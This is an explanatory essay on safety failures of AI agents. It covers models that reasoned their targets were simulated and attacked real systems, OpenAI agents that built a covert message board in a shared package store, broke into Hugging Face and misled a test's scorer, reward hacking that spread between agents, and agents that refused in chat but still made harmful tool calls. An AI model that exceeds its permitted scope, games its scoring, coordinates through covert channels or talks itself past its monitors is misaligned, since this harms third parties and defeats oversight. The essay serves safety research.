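Virtual worlds were appealing partly because an AI unsure whether its surroundings were real might behave well in case they were simulated. Mythos 5 and the internal research model were also unsure, or said they were, but used that uncertainty as a reason to go ahead.

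The two cases differ in what the AI wants. Let q be the probability it assigns to being in a simulation. Suppose a hostile AI gains G by escaping into the real world and loses L if it attempts an escape in a simulation and its operators catch it. An attempt is worth

(1 − q)G − qL

to it, which falls as q rises. Now take a model that only wants to finish its task. Finishing is worth V, and the model objects to harm H, but only if the people harmed are real. An attack is worth

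V − (1 − q)H

which rises with q. If V is 1 and H is 10, the model attacks only when q is above 0.9. Telling it that it is in a simulation makes the hostile AI more careful and the task-driven model less careful.

Both formulas assume that the AI settles on q first and then decides what to do. Mythos 5 often seemed to decide first and then adjust q to suit its plan. An operator can't restrain a model that does this by changing its beliefs. When researchers asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, it answered 5%. When they asked why it was proceeding at 5%, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. Overall, when Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm and then had to explain why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

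Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026* and found much the same. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems to a lesser degree. These results usefully support Anthropic's account because a different organisation designed the experiments.

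Models may pick up the habit of assuming they are in a simulation from training, where they practise on imitation websites and applications and the assumption is true. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used this assumption to justify reckless or dishonest acts, such as paying with a colleague's credit card. But the behaviour became less common as training went on, so the model doesn't appear to have learned it directly from the rewards, and Anthropic didn't find a single root cause.

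### Configuration, prompt, safeguards or model?

The Next Web argues that Anthropic's four incidents show a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, since the same partner built all the environments. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But the same model also behaved badly in an environment that AISI ran itself, where AISI had deliberately opened the connection, so one company's faulty setup can't be the whole explanation.

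The misleading prompt probably mattered most for the two models that talked about a simulation. It explains less about Opus 4.7, which identified its target as a real company 89% of the time when researchers interrupted its run to ask, but also said 75% of the time that it had permission. Adding a registration record that showed an established business barely changed how often it went on to access the company's site (69% without the record, 67% with it). A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read pages. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 had lacked a clear boundary. AISI's agents hadn't been told to stay off the internet or leave real people alone either, and AISI had no reason to pretend they were offline because it wanted them to download tools.

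Safeguards would have stopped much of this. The filters on Fable 5, Anthropic's public model, would have ended all three of the runs Anthropic tested them on. But because the task was hacking, they would have ended the runs near the start, preventing the test as well as the incident. The classifier from Claude Code's auto mode, which checks individual actions, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's.

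Another monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left only the messages, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Both the model and the monitor had accepted the argument that nothing was real. Missing safeguards allowed the attacks to proceed, but they don't explain why the models attempted them.

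Anthropic compared the dispositions of several models by running them through a simulated version of the exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. The setup was the same for all of them, so most of this difference must come from the models. The rates are probably too high, because the software running the test was designed to provoke bad behaviour. Whenever a model took a severely harmful action, it had correctly described at least part of its surroundings as fake.

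Anthropic can partly explain Mythos 5's result. It trained two versions of the model and gave one of them impossible tasks in which it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The company released the other version because its staff found it more usable, a decision it now calls a mistake. In a later experiment, a copy given more training on such tasks scored 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Newer models have had better results, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models noticing that they are being tested.

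These explanations compete less than they seem to, because an incident needs several things to go wrong together:

P(incident) = P(route out) × P(attack | route out) × P(nothing blocks it | attack)

The configuration sets the first factor, the second depends mostly on the model and its prompt, and the third depends mostly on safeguards. Reducing any one of them to zero would be enough. Nobody knows how to reduce the second to zero, and a persuasive model can raise the third. An operator can bring the first close to zero with ordinary network controls and check the result before starting the model.

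### Closing the connection

Anthropic now asks outside testers to block internet access by default and to confirm the block before every evaluation. The sandbox's only outbound connection should be to the service that runs the model, and the access keys should be kept outside the sandbox. Before the real test, testers should have the model try to escape under close supervision. They should also check that each task has a solution, and run a monitor that can end the exercise if the model leaves its permitted scope. AISI has decided that its staff must justify internet access each time, and is adding monitors that can block an action as it happens.

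Anthropic also now wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". Neither sentence blocks access, but the instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, whereas the factual claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to explain away evidence that it is online.

Even a carefully isolated system can have an undiscovered flaw, as OpenAI's sandbox did. Many useful agents can't be isolated because their work is online. Operators can limit them to certain sites, but some of those sites may also let an agent send data. Many coding agents need GitHub, for example, which is where AISI's agent submitted its malicious code. Operators therefore have to control what these agents can send as well as which sites they can reach.

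It isn't yet clear whether European law requires any of this for models that a company is still testing. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that the European Commission has asked both companies how they contain and test their models, but that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. The exemption is harder to defend when tests affect anyone other than the companies running them.

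## Separate runs that share an environment

The fifth assumption, that runs are independent, fails if agents can reach each other, which may be possible even when the operator has closed every route to the internet. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work alone exchanged messages through a service they all used. About 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* ranks this as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models.

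### How separate copies affect each other

Two agents running on the same model have no memory in common. If run 1 produces output a from context x_1, and run 2 produces output b from context x_2, then

P(a, b | x_1, x_2) = p_w(a | x_1) × p_w(b | x_2)

This holds even when the two agents work closely together, because it takes the contexts as given. But if run 2 opens a file that run 1 wrote, x_2 depends on what run 1 did, so the runs are not independent even though the model calls still are.

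Giving each run its own sandbox separates the agents' files and programs. But however good the sandboxes are, one run can still affect another through a service they both use, if it can change the service in a way the other can detect.

Separate runs can communicate through a shared service even if it has no feature for sending messages. OpenAI's agents used a package store, a server that supplies free software so that agents can install it without going online. Such a store usually keeps a copy of whatever anyone requests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that requested pages with made-up names, which left those names in the store for others to find. A request to read something can therefore also write data, which makes the store a covert channel in Lampson's terms.

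Copies of one model are also well placed to find each other, because they tend to react to the same obstacle in the same way. METR found that agents independently started two message boards within about five hours, and that two agents independently thought of setting up personal mailboxes. Agents often understood messages that looked too short to make sense, perhaps because the sender was a copy working on a similar task.

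Separate runs of the same model are not fully independent, even when they can't communicate, because a fault in the model is present in every copy. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson warns that many copies could start misbehaving together, either because one influences the next or because something in their shared environment triggers it in all of them.

### From a missing file to a message board

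OpenAI runs each agent in its own container, a walled-off computing environment. In the spring of 2026, many of these containers used the same package store, a program called Artifactory, with the same login credential. According to OpenAI's technical report, the first note appeared in the store on May 12, during a training run. An agent couldn't reach a protein database file it needed, so it asked other agents to upload it. Starting the next day, other agents found notes like this and added their own. The shared credential already let them read and write, so they didn't have to exploit a security flaw.

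By May 26, agents had used the store to reach the internet, partly with information from the message board. An internal team noticed the board and the forbidden internet access around that time. On June 26, agents taking a hacking test gained administrator control of the store, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call worked out that agents were using the store as a message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop.

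The agents' traffic crashed the store late on July 4. OpenAI took it offline on July 5, brought a rebuilt version online on July 6 and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. By the evening of July 8, the agents had a new board.

The agents built this channel out of folder names. The agent that started it had concluded that its task was impossible, and had noticed that other agents could see the names of any folders it created in the store. Its first message asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by July 13 the total was more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority took part. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

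The board gave these agents a memory that outlasted their runs. About ten hours after the first message, a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself. The founder posted a compressed file of notes for it, and the newer agent later organised hundreds of others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to this agent. When a fault returned an agent's container to an earlier state, the agent lost its recent memory but its messages stayed on the board, so some agents began backing up their notes there.

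In much of their joint work, the agents tried to mislead the test's automated scorer about how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says this did not improve their scores.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to carry out experiments that could help only the others. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle designs required each oracle to care only about the reward from its current episode, but these agents gave up their own reward to help other runs.

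### The break-in

On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Another agent reproduced the method and shared it, and by the afternoon agents were running their own commands there. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. They ran code on 41 of the company's production workers, which process users' datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

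Many agents wrote in their reasoning that this was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One paused because it was outside its task, but resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. The board had become a way for parties with no authority to give agents instructions, just as a planted email can give instructions to an assistant.

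A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and METR couldn't find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13 and announced on July 16 that AI agents had attacked it. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that the agents were its own when it asked Hugging Face on July 20 to cancel some credentials found during its investigation, and Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because of the attack.

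Sharing discoveries helps most when a goal takes several steps. Suppose an attack needs k separate discoveries, and each of N agents has a probability p of making any one of them. If the agents work alone, one of them has to make all k discoveries itself, and the chance that at least one agent succeeds is

1 − (1 − p^k)^N

If they share everything, somebody has to make each discovery only once, and the chance is

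(1 − (1 − p)^N)^k

With 1,000 agents, a 1% chance and three discoveries, the first formula gives about 0.1% and the second more than 99.9%. When only one discovery is needed, the two are equal. This may explain Anthropic's finding, cited by Anderson, that coordinated agents discovered about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents using the same number of tokens. Finding one vulnerability is a single step, while the break-in needed a chain of steps. The second formula overestimates real groups' chances, though. OpenAI's agents also posted false theories, duplicated work and overwrote each other's files.

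### Tasks with no solution

The trouble in May began with tasks that OpenAI had accidentally broken. Four days before the first note, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive links, but it had no internet access to open them. It tried to get online through the package store and failed, leaving a file there.

The July test, ExploitGym, asks agents to break into programs using a specified flaw. It has 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them (22%). Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

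A task that no model has solved may still be possible, but METR estimates that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken through the specified flaw. That is more than the 22% that no model has solved, perhaps because models passed some of the impossible tasks by other means. An agent given such a task could report failure or look for something outside the rules, and OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up. The more they reasoned, the more likely they were to join the board.

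Which agents met therefore depended on the impossible tasks. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The 90% that joined the attack were not a random sample and may have been unusually easy to persuade, so their behaviour is poor evidence of how an agent with a solvable task would respond to the same messages.

### What the wipe left in place

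OpenAI erased the first board unintentionally. The people who rebuilt the store were closing a security hole, and the leaders handling the incident didn't know about the board. Several conditions that had helped produce the board were still present when the tests resumed. OpenAI's second response, which began on July 20, went much further.

| What could carry over | After the July 5–6 rebuild | After the response from July 20 |
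|---|---|---|
| Messages in the store | Gone, according to OpenAI | OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that had held messages |
| The shared credential | No longer given to new runs | No access to the store at all |
| One store for many runs | Still in use | Removed from the research environment |
| Unsolvable tasks | Still in the test | OpenAI blocked the whole test |
| The research model's weights | Still in use | Locked away, with training stopped |

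Agents soon left new material in the rebuilt store. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found some of it in a readable part of the store and used it to regain administrator access. The information carried over through the shared files, so the second model needed no memory of the first.

### Did the weights carry the board over?

The new board is a harder case because its predecessor's messages were gone. OpenAI says the agents that rebuilt the board came from a model trained while the earlier one existed. According to Willison's timeline, which draws on an OpenAI talk at a security conference, this model began training on June 11 and could use messages left by previous models.

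Training could have preserved some of the board's effect on agents' behaviour. If an agent reads a note, uses it to complete its task and receives a reward, training adjusts the weights to make similar behaviour more likely. Deleting the note later doesn't reverse the adjustment. A new agent would start with an empty context and an empty store, but would be more likely to look for notes or leave them.

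OpenAI has some evidence that training encouraged this kind of behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The company says training reinforced the use of improvised channels and probably made the message board a more obvious idea.

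But the habit may not have come from the first board. OpenAI believes it grew out of legitimate training, in which agents work together through an official collaboration tool. If so, the model might have built a board in July even without the one in May. The agents in May also seem to have thought of leaving notes without an earlier board to learn from.

The second board appeared in about a day, whereas the first developed over weeks. The difference is suggestive but hard to interpret, because OpenAI had just started tens of thousands of agents at once, with budgets that let some run for days and with many tasks they couldn't solve. Even a model that had never seen a message board might have found one quickly under those conditions.

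METR's account suggests that the founder discovered the idea for itself. The agent first created folders to see whether they would help it cheat, and only about seven hours later wrote that their names could carry messages. It was unaware of the smaller board that other agents had started that same day, and its method differed from the one used in May, when agents had written notes in files. This counts against the idea that the model's weights already contained a method for building a board. It is much weaker evidence about a general inclination, because a model can acquire a habit in training without any record of its source.

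The timing is consistent with carry-over through the weights but doesn't establish it. A better test would continue training two copies of the same model on the same tasks, one with a store shared across runs and the other with a separate store for each run. Researchers would then give both copies an empty shared service and measure how often each left notes. OpenAI reports no such comparison. METR couldn't question the research model itself because OpenAI had already cut off access to it.

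### Two accounts from one set of records

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the incident. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period they examined, June 26 to July 13, and could remove non-public information from what they published. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or OpenAI's remedies. OpenAI is therefore the main source for what happened in May, and METR's work can't settle the question about the weights.

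METR received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators couldn't read them all in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR saw no sign that its reading agents lied but couldn't rule it out.

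The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the explanations of why agents acted as they did, because judging motives required far more interpretation. Tracing a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them suggested that METR had transcripts for the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

OpenAI and METR agree on the main sequence of events but describe the motive for the break-in differently. OpenAI emphasises that agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the test would score them. METR's data suggest that most agents wanted both. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, METR's AI analysts found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 were interested in solutions or other agents' attempts.

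In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that OpenAI's technical report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning. OpenAI's shorter article quotes some, and METR quotes more, although OpenAI limited it to thirty verbatim extracts. METR got all its records from OpenAI, so anything missing from those records could be missing from both accounts.

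### Cheating in controlled experiments

Nobody reran the July test with the same agents but no message board, so we can't tell from the incident how much the agents changed each other's behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies a simpler version of this question in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Each agent worked in its own copy of the problem, but in the team experiments it could also open a shared record of its teammates' code submissions, usually marked as accepted or rejected by an automatic check. As at OpenAI, the agents had separate workspaces but shared one source of information.

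| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agents' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, almost always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| A network of 256 agents, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| A network of 256 agents, with at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

These results are for one model, gpt-5.6-luna. In several experiments, Vaid planted the same cheat and changed only its label, so those experiments are good evidence that the label affected behaviour. The last two rows are weaker evidence because Vaid planted only one cheater in each network and the others began cheating on their own. Still, in networks without warnings, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

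Agents seem to have taken the acceptance of code as permission to cheat. When Vaid told 68 lone agents that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 cheated without any example to copy. Among 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such message, four cheated. When a teammate had cheated, the record also gave agents working code for a test that honest code couldn't pass. OpenAI's message board similarly contained techniques and signs that other agents approved of using them.

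Seeing an accepted cheat also affected later work. When agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those who had seen one cheated, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. The weights were fixed throughout, so most of the effect must have been in the first agent's context, and starting a new agent removed that part. Such a reset looks fairly effective when the model isn't being trained at the same time. OpenAI's first board appeared during training, so its effect wasn't limited to the agents' contexts.

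The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in another study, so one good result doesn't show that a model will resist cheating in every setting. All of these experiments used programming problems that honest agents couldn't pass, so they don't show whether cheating would spread as easily when honest work could succeed.

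### Separate storage and a watched service

The most direct remedy is to give each run its own storage and delete it when the run ends. For a package store, this could mean a private copy of an approved set of packages, or a cache that no other run can see. A shared read-only store is less reliable, because requests can still leave traces, as the made-up page names did. Operators need this separation in training as much as in testing, because a model that uses one leftover note during training can learn to do so habitually.

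Each run should also have its own credentials, so that operators can see which run wrote something and cut it off without stopping the others. But credentials alone don't keep runs apart. After OpenAI removed the shared credential in early July, agents built the second board through a part of the store that required no login.

Independence between runs also depends on network isolation. Separate storage achieves little if agents can reach the internet and use a public website as shared storage. METR found some agents exchanging files through outside services during the incident, and AISI's agents used accounts that earlier runs had left behind.

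Where agents have to share a service, operators should monitor the service as well as each agent. Creating one folder looks harmless in a single transcript, but the pattern was obvious in the store. The part that held the second board contained about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files. METR's impression from a first look was that fewer than 5% of the remaining entries came from ordinary use. Routinely comparing the store's contents with the packages that agents needed would probably have exposed the board quickly.

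Staff also have to act on the warning. OpenAI staff saw signs of the first board in late May and again on June 27, but the work continued both times. The company is now making unauthorised coordination between runs a reason to escalate. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also training models to recognise broken tasks and stop, which would give agents less reason to seek help.

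Some agents need to build on each other's work. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, because a warning helps much less once a cheat has been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82% copied one marked as accepted. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Removing the cheat from the record might work better, but Vaid hasn't tested that.

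Before a large test, operators can check whether runs are separate by having an agent in one run try every available way to leave a marker and an agent in another run try to find it. If the second agent finds the marker, the runs aren't separate. If it doesn't, a more capable pair of agents might still find a channel, so operators should repeat the check whenever they change the model or add a shared service.

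## What tests of a model show about the agent built from it

Checking whether one run of the agent has access to a marker left by another tests the whole system, and sampling the model's answers can't replace that check. Most safety testing still begins with answers, because testers can easily collect and grade thousands of them. The sixth assumption is that testing the model's answers is enough to test the system.

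A model's failure rate depends on which contexts it receives. Write p_w(bad | x) for the probability that the model gives a harmful output in context x, and d(x) for how often that context comes up. The average failure rate is

Σ_x d(x) × p_w(bad | x)

The same model can fail at very different rates in a chat test and in an agent because it receives different contexts. The contexts in a chat test are mostly short questions that testers wrote. An agent's contexts contain web pages, error messages and a long record of its own actions, and each action affects which contexts come next.

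### How small risks add up over a run

Suppose every step of a run has the same probability p of being harmful, and the steps are independent. The chance that a run of n steps contains at least one harmful step is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A chatbot that gives one bad answer in a thousand seems fairly safe, but an agent with the same error rate at each step (p = 0.001) would do something harmful in about 39% of 500-step runs (n = 500).

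For a 500-step run to have only a 1% chance of going wrong, the per-step error rate p would have to be about one in 50,000. Testers would need roughly 150,000 harmless outputs in a row to be 95% confident of that. The spot check of 1,000 answers once proposed for oracles can only rule out error rates above about 0.3%, and at 0.3% a 500-step run has a 78% chance of going wrong.

The steps of a real run aren't independent, because they share a growing context, and this can make the formula too pessimistic. If 99 runs in 100 are harmless and a tenth of the steps in the remaining one are harmful, the average is still one harmful step in a thousand. But only 1% of runs contain any harmful steps, and each of those runs contains about 50. Agents can also change course. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model under attack often starts on a harmful task, then recovers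 and refuses to continue. In a chat, the dangerous information may already be on the screen by then, but an agent that stops at step three of eight may have done little damage.

The formula can also underestimate the risk. If testers measure p on short contexts and the true rate rises to 0.005 after the first 100 steps, a 500-step run has an 88% chance of containing a harmful step. Steps that are harmless separately can also do harm together, as Jing and colleagues point out about sequences of tool calls. For example, trying to log in to a website is ordinary, but *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as harmful if it tries to guess the login to someone's account more than three times. A tester who marks each attempt separately may find nothing wrong.

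It is therefore better to count harmful runs than harmful steps. If 300 complete runs are all harmless, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such runs are harmful, regardless of how the steps within a run affect each other. At 500 steps each, these runs contain the same 150,000 steps as before. The runs must be independent of one another and resemble real use, which is hard to arrange when real runs last for days. Kasneci and Kasneci also recommend testing whole interactions and deciding in advance when a gradual build-up of risk calls for a human to step in.

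### When an agent reads the results of its own actions

Fixed test questions are also limited because they don't change in response to the model's answers. An agent's actions affect what it reads next, so its behavior can drift as it responds to the effects of its earlier actions.

Alexander Pan and colleagues studied this in 2024 and called it in-context reward hacking. Reward hacking usually happens in training, when a model learns to raise its score in ways its developers didn't intend. The in-context kind doesn't require training because a model with fixed parameters can still adapt its outputs through context and feedback, as *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) explains.

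The best-known example is an agent that tries to increase engagement on social media. It reads its earlier posts, writes new ones and repeats the process. Engagement is a proxy for what the account's owner wants, and angry posts tend to get more engagement. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the result as escalating toxicity, an unintended side effect.

A test of a single rewrite could easily miss a gradual rise in toxicity. If each round raised the posts' toxicity score by 5%, a tester comparing one post with the next would hardly notice, but after 20 rounds the score would be about 2.7 times as high. Resetting the agent would clear its context but leave the published posts up, so a new run that read them could continue from the same point.

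A feedback loop can also form entirely inside a system. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), which credits the idea to Pan and colleagues, describes systems in which one model writes an answer and judges it. Over several revisions, the model may learn what its own judging favours, so the score rises while the answer moves away from what the user wanted.

Later experiments found the same weakness in other settings. *COBALT* (2026) gave models programming problems with some incorrect test cases. The models could revise their code in response to the results but couldn't alter the tests. Even the latest models often followed the faulty feedback away from the behaviour their training had aimed for. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple environments for testing whether an AI does what its designers meant, so that language models could play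 them in text. It concluded that reward hacking follows from having a capable model optimise a proxy, whatever the training choices. Both experiments support the general mechanism, but neither repeats the one with social media posts, so they can't show how toxic a 2026 model's posts would become.

To catch this kind of drift, testers have to run the loop for many rounds in an environment that responds, and measure the side effect as well as the proxy. A test of the social media agent needs simulated readers who react like real ones. If the simulated readers ignore angry posts, the drift won't show up in the test.

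### Do refusals carry over from chat?

AI companies train models to refuse harmful requests, and for years they tested these refusals mainly in chat. Kumar and colleagues built BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser, each with a matching chat request. In one pair, the chat version asks for an email persuading someone to reveal their Social Security number, and the browser version adds an address to send the email to.

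GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent. The gap was much smaller for some other models. Agents running on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B attempted 11% and 10% of the requests, respectively. These figures count all attempts, whether or not they caused harm.

Kumar and colleagues then tried to find the cause of the drop in refusals by testing parts of an agent separately. Placing about 25,000 tokens of a web page before each chat request weakened refusals only in Gemini 1.5. Giving the models tools but no browser also made little difference. Refusals fell sharply only in the complete agent, perhaps because developers hadn't included such tasks in their safety training. Some agents wrote that they couldn't help, yet kept clicking, so a test that checked only for an apology would have recorded a refusal.

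AgentHarm found a smaller gap between refusals in chat and refusals as an agent. Its main test has 110 harmful tasks that each require several tool calls, and Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote chat versions of 76 of them. GPT-4o refused 50% of the agent tasks and 73% of the chat versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 89% and 95%, a difference that could be due to chance, although all four models in the comparison refused the chat versions more often. With a jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 30% of the agent tasks and 73% of the chat versions, but Claude 3 Haiku refused more often as an agent.

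Refusal rates also vary from one agent test to another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85% of AgentHarm's main tasks but only 58% of the harmful requests in *SafeArena* (2025), a test of web agents. Some of the difference must come from the tasks. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a study in which putting a model inside a coding agent made attacks 1.6 times as successful on average.

Newer models still show this gap. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six frontier models in six regulated fields. Each model sometimes refused a request in words but attempted a forbidden tool call anyway. This happened 219 times even when the developer's instructions stressed safety. Enforcing rules outside the model reduced information leaks but did not reduce the number of forbidden calls the models attempted.

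Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the gap more carefully in five open-weight models. They wrote 384 harmful requests in matching versions with and without tools, and counted only the requests that a model had refused in chat. Their measure is

gap = (requests refused in chat but followed by an unsafe tool call in the agent version) / (requests refused in chat)

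The gap ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. It also depended on the developer's instructions, as the last three columns show.

| Model | Refused in chat | Gap, neutral instructions | Gap, safety reminders | Gap, encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 25% | 3% | 20% |
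| Command R 7B | 67% | 8% | 4% | 18% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, so their chat results wouldn't have shown which made the riskier agent. Command R's figure was low because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. A version that used tools more often might do much worse.

The agent versions also name the tools to use, so the wording may account for some of the gap. Gupta and colleagues also found that a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring it to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. Weaker refusal activity is therefore part of the explanation, but fixing it directly would also make the agent less useful.

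*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) examined models that can search for information and found that for 34% of their harmful search calls, the model wrote a refusal in the same turn, after issuing the call. Further training on text refusals, with no tool calls in the data, reduced harmful searches by 20 to 62 percentage points in three models. The results for other models were inconclusive, and each result came from a single training run.

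*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found that current frontier models sometimes comply with requests when controlling a robot that they refuse in chat. The study used one wording for each task and had few trials per condition. It also warns that models may refuse more often when they notice a test, in which case the true gap between chat and robot behavior would be larger.

A good refusal rate in chat is some evidence that an agent built from the model will also refuse harmful requests, since safety training sometimes carries over. But a developer can't use it to predict the gap between the refusal rates in chat and in a particular agent, and changing a few lines of the developer's instructions can shift that gap by tens of percentage points. The developer has to test the agent with the tools and instructions it will actually have, and score what it does as well as what it writes.

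### What developers publish about their agents

Few developers publish such tests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information about 30 widely used agents, including chat assistants with tools, browser agents and platforms on which businesses build their own. Only four had a safety report specific to the agent: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the index found no information about outside testing for 23.

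| Type of agent | Safety information missing |
|---|---|
| Business platforms (13) | 66% |
| Browser agents (5) | 60% |
| Chat assistants with tools (12) | 44% |

An agent with a blank entry may still have been tested, because Staufer and colleagues used only public information and what companies told them. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The survey closed at the end of 2025, so it doesn't include later reports. But Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had already reported the same pattern in *The AI Agent Index*, finding plenty of information about what agents could do and little about their safety.

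Nearly all of the 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose makers publish safety reports. A company that builds an agent on one of these models may point to the model's report, but that report can't cover the permissions and tools the company added later.

Sometimes no single company can test the whole agent. HubSpot's Breeze platform, for example, runs on OpenAI's models, and HubSpot's customers set up the agents. OpenAI doesn't control what the customers connect to the agents, HubSpot can't foresee every use, and a customer can't inspect the model. Each could test its own part thoroughly and still miss a failure that occurs only when the parts are combined.

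### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that few safety questions can be answered by looking at the model alone. Their clearest example is a phishing email, which may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which is not in the model's input. A model could avoid writing such emails only by refusing to write ordinary ones too.

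They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, in places such as email scanners. Testers who attack a model should try to learn what new things it enables criminals to do, so that others can prepare. They think outsiders should lead this work, because a developer has little reason to build the strongest possible attack and discover a danger it can't fix.

Cullen O'Keefe, who works on AI law and policy, replied two months later in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He agreed with many of their points, but argued that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its surroundings, so a blanket rule in either direction doesn't help anyone choose between them.

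The disagreement is smaller than it looks from the titles. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse, and they said their argument applied less strongly to accidents, reward hacking and prompt injection. They also accepted that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful however they are used, and that models should refuse to produce them.

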